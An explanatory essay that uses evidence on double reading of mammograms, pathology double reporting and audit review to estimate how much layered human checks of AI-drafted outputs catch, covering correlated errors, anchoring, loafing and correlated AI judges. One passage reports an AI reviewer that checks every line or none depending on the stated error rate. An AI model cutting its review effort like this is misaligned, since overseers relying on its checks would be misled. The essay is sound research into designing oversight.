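# What Evidence on Double Reading Says About Layered Human Review of AI Outputs

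## What is double reading, and why compare it with checking AI outputs?

Double reading means that two people each judge the same case before anyone decides what to do about it. The standard example is breast screening in Europe, where two trained readers examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and the service uses both opinions to decide whether to call the woman back for tests. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading rather than single reading. In the United States, one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023). Pathologists similarly re-examine each other's slides, and audit firms pass their files up through several ranks for review.

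Human review of AI outputs often works in a similar way. One person checks an output, then someone more senior checks it again, in the hope of catching what the first person missed. This sequence is a review chain. Few experiments have measured how many errors get past several successive reviewers of an AI system's outputs, whereas screening programmes have counted what their readers miss for decades. Most claims about review chains therefore rest on analogy with screening, and the strength of that analogy depends on how closely the workflows match.

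### A mammogram

A woman of 59 in England attends routine breast screening every three years. The first reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, compares her images with her earlier ones if the service holds them, and enters an opinion in the national screening database. A second reader then does the whole job again from the images. In its guidance, the NHS Breast Screening Programme (2024) makes the second reading mandatory and expects every reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year.

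The guidance does not settle whether the second reader may see the first reader's opinion or should be blinded to it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* that when the blind option is on, the software shows the word "Entered" in place of the first opinion. A determined reader could still find the opinion in the paper notes, but at screening volumes hardly anyone has the time. The second reader was blinded for only 34.2% of the 1,119,191 women in their data. The paper still describes the readers in general as having worked "independently", a word that in this literature often means only that two people looked. In Scotland, the second reader starts out blinded but may choose to see the first reader's opinion and name.

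If both readers pass the images, the woman goes back to routine screening. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration. Some English centres also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged, to limit the number of women they recall, or call back for further tests. ("Routine recall" on an NHS form instead means an ordinary invitation three years later.) Out of every thousand women in the English data, the two readers disagreed about roughly 35, the service recalled about 41, and just under 9 turned out to have cancer.

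### A biopsy slide

After a surgeon removes a piece of tissue, a pathologist examines it under a microscope and writes a diagnosis. Sometimes a colleague examines it too. Pathologists often call this double reporting, but the term is loose. In *Quality assurance in histopathology and cytopathology reporting practice*, now-archived guidance for Britain's Royal College of Pathologists, Helliwell and Allen (2009) use it for anything from a rapid glance that confirms the diagnostic category to a full review of every slide alongside the patient's scans. Reviewers also vary in how much they know of the first diagnosis. At some services they don't know it at all, as in the Dutch laboratories in *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading*, where experts re-read selected cell samples.

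Nobody double-reports every case. Helliwell and Allen doubt even a simple rule such as "all new diagnoses of malignancy", because in some cancers a second look finds very few errors, and it might be more useful to re-read certain biopsies that the first pathologist called negative. They are firm, though, that one signatory is responsible for the report, however many colleagues looked at the slide. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* describes a similar position in liability law, where the first pathologist generally stays liable and a consultant may share liability for a mistaken opinion.

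### An audit file

An audit is an outside firm's examination of a company's accounts. A junior member of the team, the preparer, might test whether a sample of recorded sales matches the invoices, then write up the test and its conclusion in a working paper. A senior reads the paper and sends back questions. A manager then reads the file, usually focusing less on single invoices and more on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The engagement partner, who signs the audit opinion, reviews the matters that needed the most judgement.

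Certain audits then get an engagement quality review, by a partner or equivalent from outside the team, before the firm issues its report. The international auditing standard-setter IAASB's *International Standard on Quality Management (ISQM) 2, Engagement Quality Reviews* governs who may do this review and how. Under the American counterpart, from the accountants' body AICPA, the reviewer evaluates the team's "significant judgments" and the conclusions drawn from them. The reviewer does not check whether the whole audit complied with the standards, and the review does not change the responsibility of the partner leading the audit. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, says a reviewer's competence and capabilities include having enough time.

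### A memo drafted by an AI system

Suppose a client asks a law firm whether it can leave a supply contract early, and an AI system drafts a six-page memo with twelve citations. The draft omits the one recent judgment that defeats its argument. A junior lawyer looks up the citations, corrects two, softens a sentence and sends the memo on. Checking the citations won't reveal the missing judgment, and the corrections make the memo look cleaner. A senior lawyer then reads it, thinks about whether the argument holds, and signs.

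The AI system is the author here, the junior lawyer is the first reader and the senior lawyer is the second. Mammography has no author, since an X-ray contains no conclusion that a reader could be tempted to accept. The junior lawyer starts with a finished argument and is therefore vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

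Layers of human oversight can also be different jobs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a real-time layer in which people correct single outputs, a systemic layer in which developers watch for drift across many outputs, and a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. The two lawyers are both in the real-time layer, looking at the same six pages, and evidence on double reading can inform this kind of repeated review.

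### Where the workflows differ

| | Does the second person see the first verdict? | Repeat the work, or check a product? | Who answers for a miss? | Does the truth come out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | Depends on the centre | Repeat | The service; each reader's opinion stays on record | Partly, within a few years |
| Biopsy slide | Usually depends on local custom | Either | The signatory | Sometimes, as the disease develops |
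| Audit file | Yes | Mostly check a product | The engagement partner | Seldom, and late |
| AI-drafted memo | Yes, as corrections or a clean text | Check a product | The lawyer who signs | Rarely, unless someone contests the advice |

The memo is more like the audit file than the mammogram in most of these respects, but unfortunately the best data come from mammography.

A screening service can easily blind the second reader to the first opinion, since the second reader examines the images from scratch anyway. To blind a lawyer to an AI system's memo, a law firm would have to hand over only the client's question and pay for a second piece of research, because no one can check a memo without reading it. The firm could easily blind the senior lawyer to the junior's verdict by passing on the original draft without the corrections, but the senior lawyer would then spend expensive time finding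 the same two bad citations the junior had already found.

The last column matters because a service that learns the correct answers can count its misses and change its routine. Without that feedback, its records look much the same whether the second check is excellent or useless.

### The measures, with invented counts

Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. Each reader, working alone, would flag 75 of the women with cancer and 425 healthy women, but the readers would not flag exactly the same women in either group. These counts are invented, but a real service's would be similar.

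| | First reader alone | Recall if either reader flags | Recall after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 75 | 85 | 83 |
| Cancers missed | 25 | 15 | 17 |
| Healthy women flagged | 425 | 615 | 317 |
| Healthy women passed | 9,475 | 9,285 | 9,583 |

Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the process flags, which is 75% for the first reader alone. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes, here 9,475 of 9,900, or 95.7%. The recall rate is the share of everyone screened who is flagged, here 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 75 of 500, or 15%. It is low mostly because cancer is rare among the women screened.

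Recalling every woman whom either reader flags raises sensitivity to 85% and lowers specificity to 93.8%. In the example, an arbiter then reviews the 400 cases on which the readers disagreed, and recalls 18 of the 20 women with cancer and 82 of the 380 without. Specificity ends at 96.8% and positive predictive value at about 21%, but the arbiter dismisses two cancers that one reader had spotted. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) states the general rule that an arbitrator can raise specificity but not sensitivity. An arbiter who sees only flagged cases cannot find a cancer that both readers passed.

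The catch rate is the share of the errors reaching a reviewer that the reviewer finds. For a second reader only the first reader's misses count. There were 25 of those and the second reader found 10, a catch rate of 40%, even though the same person's sensitivity over all the women is 75%. If the two readers' mistakes had nothing to do with each other, the second should have found about 19 of the 25. The shortfall is the mark of correlated errors: some cancers are faint enough that anybody would tend to miss them. (Real services do gain from the second reader. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 Dutch screens, the count of detected cancers rose from 616 to 698.)

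A real service could not fill in this table on the day of screening. Further tests and biopsies show whether the women it recalls have cancer, but it has to wait to learn about the women it does not recall. A cancer diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is called an interval cancer, and services use these cancers to estimate what the readers missed. The estimate is rough because some interval cancers grew after the screen and were not visible on it, while some missed cancers cause no symptoms before the next round. Cooper and colleagues counted a woman as missed if the service had not recalled her and an interval cancer followed within three years. In the evidence review behind its advice on double reading, the European Commission (2019) took its sensitivity figures from three studies with follow-up of one, two and three years, and rated the evidence as less certain partly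 because of those follow-up periods. Interval cancers are also useful for teaching. According to the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, readers who review images with very subtle signs of malignancy have become better at detecting small cancers.

These measures carry over to memos if "cancer" is replaced with "serious error". Only interval cancers lack a ready counterpart, because no registry records bad legal advice that two lawyers approved.

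### Anchoring and diffused responsibility

Correlated errors would limit a second check even if both people did their best. Two further suspicions are that having a first checker affects the second person's judgement and that it affects their effort.

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier verdict on a later judgement. Radiologists call the resulting mistakes alliterative errors, a term Cooper and colleagues trace to a monograph by a radiologist named Smith. In Smith's account, the second reader looks at the earlier report before the images and then tends to adopt its position, so a missed abnormality stays missed and an overcalled harmless one stays overcalled. The other suspected problem is diffused responsibility, where nobody feels that the case is theirs. Researchers measure this as social loafing, which means working less hard on a task because others share it. A reader can loaf just from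 knowing that there is another reader, even without knowing what that reader decided.

Anchoring and loafing need different remedies. A service can reduce anchoring by hiding the first verdict, or at least by making the second reader commit to an opinion before seeing it. To reduce loafing, it has to make each person's contribution visible. English screening does this to a degree, with yearly figures that compare each reader's cancer detection and recall rates with the national average. Neither remedy does much about the other problem. A reader who can't see the first verdict still knows that a colleague is reading the same images, and can still make less effort. A fully accountable reader who has seen the first verdict can try very hard and still be anchored by it. Accountability might even make anchoring worse, if a junior reader expects to have to defend every disagreement with a senior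 one.

When two lawyers in a row pass a bad memo, we cannot tell from the outcome alone which of these happened, or whether the error was just hard to spot. Looking at first readers can help, because they can loaf but have no earlier verdict to anchor on. False alarms can also help, because anchoring should lead the second reader to repeat the first reader's, and there is no obvious reason why loafing would. A cleaner test would hide the first verdict from some reviewers and, separately, tell some that nobody else will check the case.

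## How much should a second check help in theory?

Suppose a firm's AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong. One reviewer with a catch rate of 70% finds 28 of the errors and leaves 12. Now add a second reviewer who is equally good and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the first reviewer's. The second reviewer finds 70% of the remaining 12, which leaves 3.6. (Fractions of an error are averages over many such batches.)

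If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, independent reviewers both miss an error with probability

P(both miss) = m₁ · m₂

which here is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 3.6 of the 40. A third independent reviewer would bring the count down to about 1.1.

Engineers use the same arithmetic for machines. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with separate brake circuits, where two circuits that each fail one time in ten fail together one time in a hundred. More layers make the theoretical risk look much smaller. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether AI safeguards are independent, shows that safeguards that each fail 1% of the time could in principle all fail together only once in ten billion.

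### When reviewers miss the same errors

Human reviewers rarely make unrelated mistakes. The correlation coefficient ρ measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 when one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 when two equally good reviewers always miss together. By definition, ρ is the covariance of the two misses divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is P(both miss) − m₁m₂, and a yes-or-no event with probability m has standard deviation √(m(1−m)). Rearranging gives

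P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

If both miss rates are 0.3 and ρ is 0.4, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.174, so about 7 of the 40 errors get past both. The second reviewer now catches only 42% of what the first one missed. The 0.4 is only an illustration, but it isn't extreme. In the earlier invented screening counts, where the second reader found 10 of 25 missed cancers, ρ is about 0.47.

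This can happen even if the reviewers don't influence each other. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 1% of them, while the other 20 are hard, and each reviewer misses 59%. Each still misses 30% overall, and whether one misses a given error doesn't affect whether the other does. But both miss 35% of the hard errors (0.59 × 0.59), which again leaves 7, and blinding the second reviewer would not change that. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that the same is true of machines in general. Whenever the chance of failure varies with the conditions, backup components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

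A second reviewer who finds different errors hard to catch does help. If the second reviewer misses 59% of the errors that are easy for the first and 1% of those that are hard for the first, each still catches 70% of errors, but only about 0.2 of an error survives both checks, and ρ is −0.4. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the same possibility for programs that teams write by different methods, but presents a negative covariance as unlikely. For the legal memo, the calculation suggests that the firm should have one lawyer check the citations and another search for missing judgments, since two lawyers checking citations will tend to miss the same things.

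Correlation also reduces the benefit of a second check more when the reviewers are good. If each misses only 1% of errors, independent reviewers both miss one in 10,000, but with ρ at 0.4 they both miss about 41 in 10,000. Some errors are invisible to everyone. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that no amount of redundancy can push the failure rate below the rate of common-cause failures. For example, ten lawyers are no more likely than one to find a missing judgment if it isn't in the database that the whole firm searches.

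There is no good general figure for ρ among human reviewers. When two reviewers have the same miss rate m, the chance that the second misses what the first missed simplifies to ρ + (1−ρ)m. The nuclear industry has used an equation of this form for over four decades, in a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), to estimate how much one human error raises the chance of the next. THERP sets ρ at 5%, 14.3% or 50% for "low", "moderate" or "high" dependence. In the example, those values would leave 4.0, 4.8 or 7.8 errors.

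But Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the percentages never had any empirical or theoretical basis. Their own estimates come from students operating a simulated reactor and range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate is based on only one or two double failures in at most 16 trials, and none of the students was reviewing anyone's work.

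Researchers have better figures for AI judges, because many of them can easily judge the same thousand items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391. Kohli calculates the equivalent number of independent votes as k/(1+(k−1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the mean correlation between their errors. The nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. By the same formula, two reviewers with ρ at 0.4 count as about 1.4 independent votes.

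Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, and that panel beat every one of its members. On Kohli's three sets of questions, the human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. People may share fewer errors than language models do, but those annotators also supplied the answer key, which makes the comparison less reliable.

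### A second reviewer who copies

If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's verdict every time, ρ is 1, the formula gives 0.3, and all 12 errors remain, each now with two signatures. The second signature is informative only if the reviewer might have withheld it from a bad output that the first reviewer passed, and a reviewer who copies never would. A client who sees two signatures may still reasonably trust the memo more.

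Most copying is presumably partial. A second reviewer who copies the first reviewer's judgment 40% of the time, and otherwise works independently, misses 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of the errors the first one missed. That leaves 7 errors, as many as when half the errors were hard and nobody copied.

Agreement rates can be misleading. On the 40 errors, independent reviewers reach the same verdict 58% of the time, reviewers with ρ at 0.4 reach it 75% of the time, and a copier always agrees. A firm that treated agreement as a sign of quality would rate the copier highest. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) raises this problem for pairs of AI checkers, whose agreement can mean that both are right or that both are wrong. It partly solves the problem by pairing each claim with its logical opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. If both checkers accept both claims,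 they must share an error.

### When sharing the job reduces effort

Loafing lowers each reviewer's catch rate. If sharing the job lowers it from 70% to about 45%, each reviewer misses about 55% of errors, and two independent reviewers both miss about 0.55², or 30%. That is the same miss rate as one reviewer at full effort, so the firm pays for two reviewers and still lets 12 errors through. If their errors also correlate at 0.4, a fall in each reviewer's catch rate to 55% is enough to cancel the benefit.

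This can happen only if both reviewers slack off. If one of them still catches 70% of the errors and the firm acts on every flag, at most 12 get through, whatever the other reviewer does.

A drop to 45% follows from a simple model of self-interest. In Cheng (2005), *Redundancy and Reliability*, each member of a team weighs their own effort against a punishment that everybody suffers if an error escapes. An extra colleague makes an escape less likely, so everyone is less careful. Whether the team still improves depends on how much effort members save by being slightly less careful.

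If each halving of the miss rate takes a reviewer the same extra effort, as it would if every re-read caught half of the remaining errors, reviewers fall exactly on the boundary of Cheng's condition, and a team of any size lets through the same number of errors. One reviewer misses 30%, two miss 55% each, and three miss 67% each, but 12 errors escape in every case. Real reviewers also have professional pride and managers who may look at their individual records, which the model leaves out. Still, people do relax to some degree. In an experiment by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, participants checked a machine less often when they believed a partner was checking it too.

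The second reviewer in a chain has another reason to relax, because there are fewer errors left to find. If the first reviewer faces an error rate of 4% and the firm fixes what they find, the second faces about 1.2%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with a stated error rate, and in 96% of reviews it looked up either every line or none. It switched from none to all at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. A person would also be tempted to check less when errors are rare, but would probably cut back more gradually.

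### Sagan's argument that more people can mean less reliability

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that adding people can make a system less reliable. He was writing about nuclear sites in the United States, where the obvious response to the September 11, 2001 attacks was to hire more guards.

Sagan describes three ways redundancy could backfire. The first is common-mode error, where an added part brings down all the others. An extra jet engine can keep a plane flying, but it can also catch fire and destroy the rest. The second is social shirking, his term for loafing. The third is overcompensation, or taking bigger risks because a backup exists. Sagan uses overcompensation to explain the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. In the extracts that Farnam Street reprints, four managers at the company that made the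 booster rockets dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that the rocket joint had a second seal, and the cold then disabled both seals.

Each has a plausible counterpart in review. A second reviewer who edits a correct memo can introduce a mistake. A team that counts on two reviewers may also send them sloppier drafts. If ρ is 0.4, the second reviewer's benefit disappears once the number of errors in the drafts rises from 40 to 69.

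The best-known part of the argument is a numerical illustration of shirking, which Bunn (2004) describes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal issue. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tries multiplying by 0.85 or 0.95 instead of subtracting. If any one guard is enough to stop an attack, the group's effectiveness is as follows.

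| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumptions, a second guard helps, and the group does worse than a lone guard only from the fifth guard on. Performance falls to zero because Sagan subtracts a fixed 15 points for each added guard. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible than subtraction, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. This is weak evidence, since the managers could be wrong.

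The 15% is an assumption. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* presents the 75% and the 15% as research findings about witnesses who call the police, but Bunn writes that no public data show how strong these effects are among guards.

Later work mostly softened Sagan's argument. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, contends that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found that common-mode error, in the form of guards secretly working for the attackers, could make the system backfire, while shirking alone only wasted money. The simulation can't show how much real guards shirk, but it does distinguish a second check that is poor value from one that is harmful. In a chain of two or three reviewers, shirking seems more likely to make the extra check poor value than harmful.

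Anecdotes about large groups are hard to interpret. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes how more than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft without noticing that its switches were apparently upside down. Norman suspects that shirking was part of the reason, but the fault may also have been one that almost anyone would miss.

### False alarms and decision rules

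The calculations so far assume that the firm acts whenever either reviewer flags an output. Under that rule, a second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the 960 sound outputs, one reviewer raises 48 false alarms, and two independent reviewers together raise about 94. The first reviewer raises 1.7 false alarms for every error caught. The second adds 5.4 for every further error caught, because fewer errors remain but almost as many sound outputs do.

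A firm could instead act only when both reviewers flag an output, or ask a third person to decide when the two disagree. The table assumes that all three are equally good. The "half are hard" column uses the 20 easy and 20 hard errors from before.

| Rule | Errors missed, independent reviewers | Errors missed, half are hard | False alarms, independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 | 12 | 48 |
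| Either flags | 3.6 | 7.0 | 94 |
| Both must flag | 20.4 | 17.0 | 2.4 |
| A third decides | 8.6 | 12.7 | 7.0 |

Requiring both reviewers to flag an error nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more errors than a single reviewer would. This rule could suit a firm where a false alarm causes a lot of trouble and a missed error is easy to fix later, but avoiding false alarms is probably not the usual reason for hiring a second reviewer.

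Arbitration looks like the best compromise if the reviewers are independent. The third person reviews only about 108 of the 1,000 outputs, and the firm misses fewer errors and raises far fewer false alarms than with one reviewer. But if half the errors are hard, arbitration misses slightly more errors than one reviewer does. The errors that two reviewers disagree on are nearly all hard ones, and an arbiter of the same ability gets 59% of those wrong. In practice an arbiter knows that the case is disputed, can spend longer on it and is often more experienced, so the arbiter should do better than this, though we need data to tell how much better.

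Majority votes among AI systems have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models with the right answer were often outvoted. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Firms with senior and junior reviewers often use a simpler rule and let the senior's verdict stand. If the senior judges every output independently and overrules the junior whenever they disagree, the firm ends up with 12 missed errors and 48 false alarms, the same as if the senior had worked alone.

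## How many errors does an independent second reader find?

Between July 2013 and January 2015, two radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms in the southern Netherlands without seeing the other's opinion (Coolen et al., 2018, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*). The service recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, without arbitration, so the second reader's contribution is easy to separate. The first readers flagged 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers flagged another 612 women and found 82 more cancers.

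The second reader recalled about 7.5 women per added cancer, compared with 4.8 for each cancer the first readers found. As in the earlier calculation, the second reader raises more false alarms per error caught than the first reader does. Of the 612 extra women recalled, 530 turned out not to have cancer, though 422 of the 612 needed only further imaging and no biopsy.

Second readers found about one additional cancer for every 1,200 mammograms they read. In *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023) reported that radiologists in Oslo took a median of 25 seconds to read a normal mammogram. At that speed, finding one additional cancer takes about eight hours of a radiologist's time. Coolen and colleagues found that radiologists account for less than 10% of the €66 cost of a Dutch screen, so dropping one of the two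 readers would save little money.

The largest count comes from *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2018), which analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women at 33 centres in England. The second reader alone spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the programme detected. The first readers flagged 4.76% of the women, and at least one reader flagged 6.19%, but arbitration cut the final recall rate to 4.08%. The whole process therefore found more cancers than the first readers did and recalled fewer women than they had flagged. Most of the second readers were not blinded. Only 12 of the 33 centres hid the first reader's opinion from the second, according to Yee in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*

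Despite these differences, second readers added about 8 cancers per 10,000 women in both countries. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) found a lower yield, 3.5 per 10,000, in an earlier series of 106,093 film mammograms from the southern Netherlands, taken from 2003 to 2006. The second readers could see the first opinion but tried not to look until they had formed their own, and the two radiologists discussed any disagreement. One radiologist alone detected 63.9% of the cancers and two detected 68.6%. The second reader added 37 cancers and 148 recalls, or four recalls per cancer. That is fewer recalls per added cancer than in the later Dutch series, probably because the earlier radiologists recalled only the more suspicious cases. A first reader flagged 1.2% of women in the earlier series and 3.0% in the later one.

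### What share of the misses does the second reader catch?

To calculate a catch rate, we also need the cancers that both readers missed. Coolen and colleagues traced 162 interval cancers over the next two years, and another six cancers were found only because a radiographer, who takes the images, had flagged them. The first readers therefore missed at least 250 cancers, and the second readers found 82 of those, a catch rate of 33%.

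Two other services allow a similar calculation. *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) compared the two radiologists' separate verdicts on 54,808 women in the Capital Region of Denmark. The first reader had a sensitivity of 65.6%, the second 61.6%, and the pair 72.0% after they settled their disagreements. For England, *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) included only the 401,682 women whose second reader was blinded.

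| Service | Cancers the first reader missed | Of these, flagged by the second | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Netherlands, 2003–06 (Duijm and colleagues) | about 278 | 37 | 13% |
| Southern Netherlands, 2013–15 (Coolen and colleagues) | 250 | 82 | 33% |
| Capital Region of Denmark, 2012–13 (von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues) | 199 | 46 | 23% |
| England, 2012–14, blinded readers only (Quinn and colleagues) | 3,343 | 418 | 13% |

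How poor these rates look depends heavily on what counts as a miss. The English figure includes cancers found at the next routine screen, about three years later, and many of those were probably not visible the first time. Counting them as misses also inflates the correlation between the two English readers' misses. That correlation is about 0.80, twice the value in the earlier example of the 40 errors, and it surely overstates how much human error the readers share.

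Even an interval cancer is often not a reading error. In a literature review, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers (2026) reports that radiologists who look back at the images consider 14% to 35% of interval cancers missed. If only those count as errors, the catch rate in the later Dutch series rises from 33% to between 57% and 74%. That range is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out some cancers that both readers overlooked and that would have surfaced only at the next screen.

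The Oslo trial that Skaane and colleagues analysed partly gets around this problem because it compared ordinary mammograms with a better test. Each of 24,301 women had an ordinary mammogram and tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional X-ray image. Four radiologists examined each woman's images separately, two of them using only the ordinary mammogram. The three-dimensional images revealed 55 cancers that both mammogram-only readers missed.

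More than six years later, four radiologists re-examined the images and decided which cancers a reader should have found on the ordinary mammogram. They chose 44 that only one of the two readers had found and 33 that both had missed (27 of the 55 and 6 of the 51 interval cancers). On average, each reader therefore missed 55 of these findable cancers, and the other reader found 22 of those 55, or 40%.

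This is probably the best estimate here of how well a second reader catches errors that a competent person could have caught, but it is still rough. The radiologists made their final judgements with all the information in front of them, and hindsight makes a faint shadow look obvious. Software also marked suspicious areas for one of the two mammogram readers.

Some of the Oslo misses look like lapses of attention. Among small, star-shaped cancers that only the three-dimensional images revealed, one of the two readers missed 28, and in 13 of those cases that reader had spent less time than readers typically spent on a normal case. A second reader should be good at catching such errors, since two people's attention rarely lapses on the same image, but should help less with hard cancers. In the Danish data, a second reader raised sensitivity by five to seven percentage points in most women.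 In the densest breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour, the first reader alone found 16 of 36 cancers and the pair found 17. These numbers are tiny, but they fit what we would expect if the remaining errors are hard ones.

### Which second readers find more?

In the earlier Dutch series, the sensitivity of the eight radiologists ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. Two of them were specialised breast radiologists, who together found 25 of the 37 cancers that the second reader added. Duijm and colleagues found no link between detection and months of experience, although all eight had read screening mammograms for at least three years. Radiologists who recalled more women tended to find more cancers, so being a good second reader may partly depend on being willing to raise false alarms.

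The expert panel behind the European Commission's advice noted larger benefits from double reading when the readers were not highly experienced. Less experienced readers also disagree more often. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (2024), in *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting*, studied a Scottish centre that double-reads the mammograms of women with symptoms. They counted disagreements on 0.7% of mammograms under an experienced team and 2.5% under a less experienced one. The experienced team's 36 disagreements led to four cancer diagnoses.

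Most services pair whichever readers are available. Gommers describes an experiment in which researchers compared every possible way of dividing 12 radiologists into pairs. The best set of pairs beat single reading, while the worst set was not significantly more sensitive than a single reader. A firm that assigns whoever is free as the second reviewer of an AI-drafted memo could likewise pay for two people and catch few more errors than one would.

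Choosing a different kind of reader may help more. Two radiographers read the film mammograms together before the Dutch radiologists saw them. They flagged 87 cancers that a single radiologist missed, more than twice as many as the second radiologist added. Recalling every woman they flagged would have meant about 760 more recalls, or nearly nine per added cancer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since there were two radiographers and they flagged women much more freely. But they found many cancers that the radiologists missed, despite having far less formal training in diagnosis.

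### Are the added cancers worth finding?

The cancers that only the second reader finds tend to be less dangerous. In England, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct, compared with 22.0% of the cancers the first reader found. The second reader's invasive cancers were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm across compared with 16.7 mm for the first reader's. They were also of lower grade, meaning they looked less aggressive under the microscope, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. In the later Dutch series, 59% of the second reader's invasive cancers had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the first reader's.

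Critics of double reading worry about overdiagnosis, where screening finds a cancer that would never have troubled the woman. She then goes through treatment she didn't need. If most of the 627 extra cancers that second readers found in England were like this, the second reader would be doing harm while appearing to raise sensitivity.

Screening is meant to find cancers while they are small, and many of the added cancers were not mild. In England, about 15% of the added invasive cancers and 57% of those in situ had the highest grade, according to Yee.

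A reduction in interval cancers, which come to notice between screens, would be stronger evidence that the second reader finds more than harmless cancers. The European Commission pooled three studies and estimated that double reading reduces interval cancers by 22%. But in one of the three, the earlier Dutch series, every woman had two readers, so nobody could observe how many interval cancers a single reader would have left. The comparison presumably counts the second reader's finds as cancers that would otherwise have surfaced between screens, which the critics dispute.

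The Dutch radiographers provide a more direct test, because the service did not act on all their flags. Of the 87 cancers they flagged and a single radiologist missed, 19 were diagnosed as interval cancers within about two years. At least a fifth of these extra finds therefore soon mattered, and the share is probably higher, since the service treated most of the others before anyone could see how they would develop.

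Some estimates of overdiagnosis in the whole programme also limit how many of the second readers' 627 cancers could be overdiagnosed. Queen Mary University of London's *Benefits of NHS Breast Screening Programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis* puts overdiagnosis at 3.7% of screen-detected cancers, which would be about 260 of the 7,055 English cancers. Even if all 260 were among the 627, most of the 627 would still be cancers worth finding. However, Gommers cites a general range of up to 10%, or about 700 of the English cancers, which is high enough that all 627 could be overdiagnosed.

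Most of the added cancers probably matter, but less on average than the ones the first reader finds. The European Commission found no estimates of double reading's effect on deaths from breast cancer. Measuring a second reviewer of memos by the number of corrections is likely to have the same problem, since a reviewer can find many clumsy sentences and still miss the mistaken judgment that defeats a memo's argument.

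### Would a lone reader have done the same?

All these studies compare two readers with a hypothetical lone reader, using the first reader's verdicts as the lone reader's results. But the first reader knew that a colleague would read the same images.

The English researchers, quoted in Radiology Business, warn that "readers working alone may operate at a different standard or recall threshold". If first readers try less hard than they would alone, the studies overstate what the second reader adds. If a lone Dutch radiologist had found 5% more cancers than the first readers did, 647 instead of 616, the second reader's contribution would have fallen from 82 cancers to 51.

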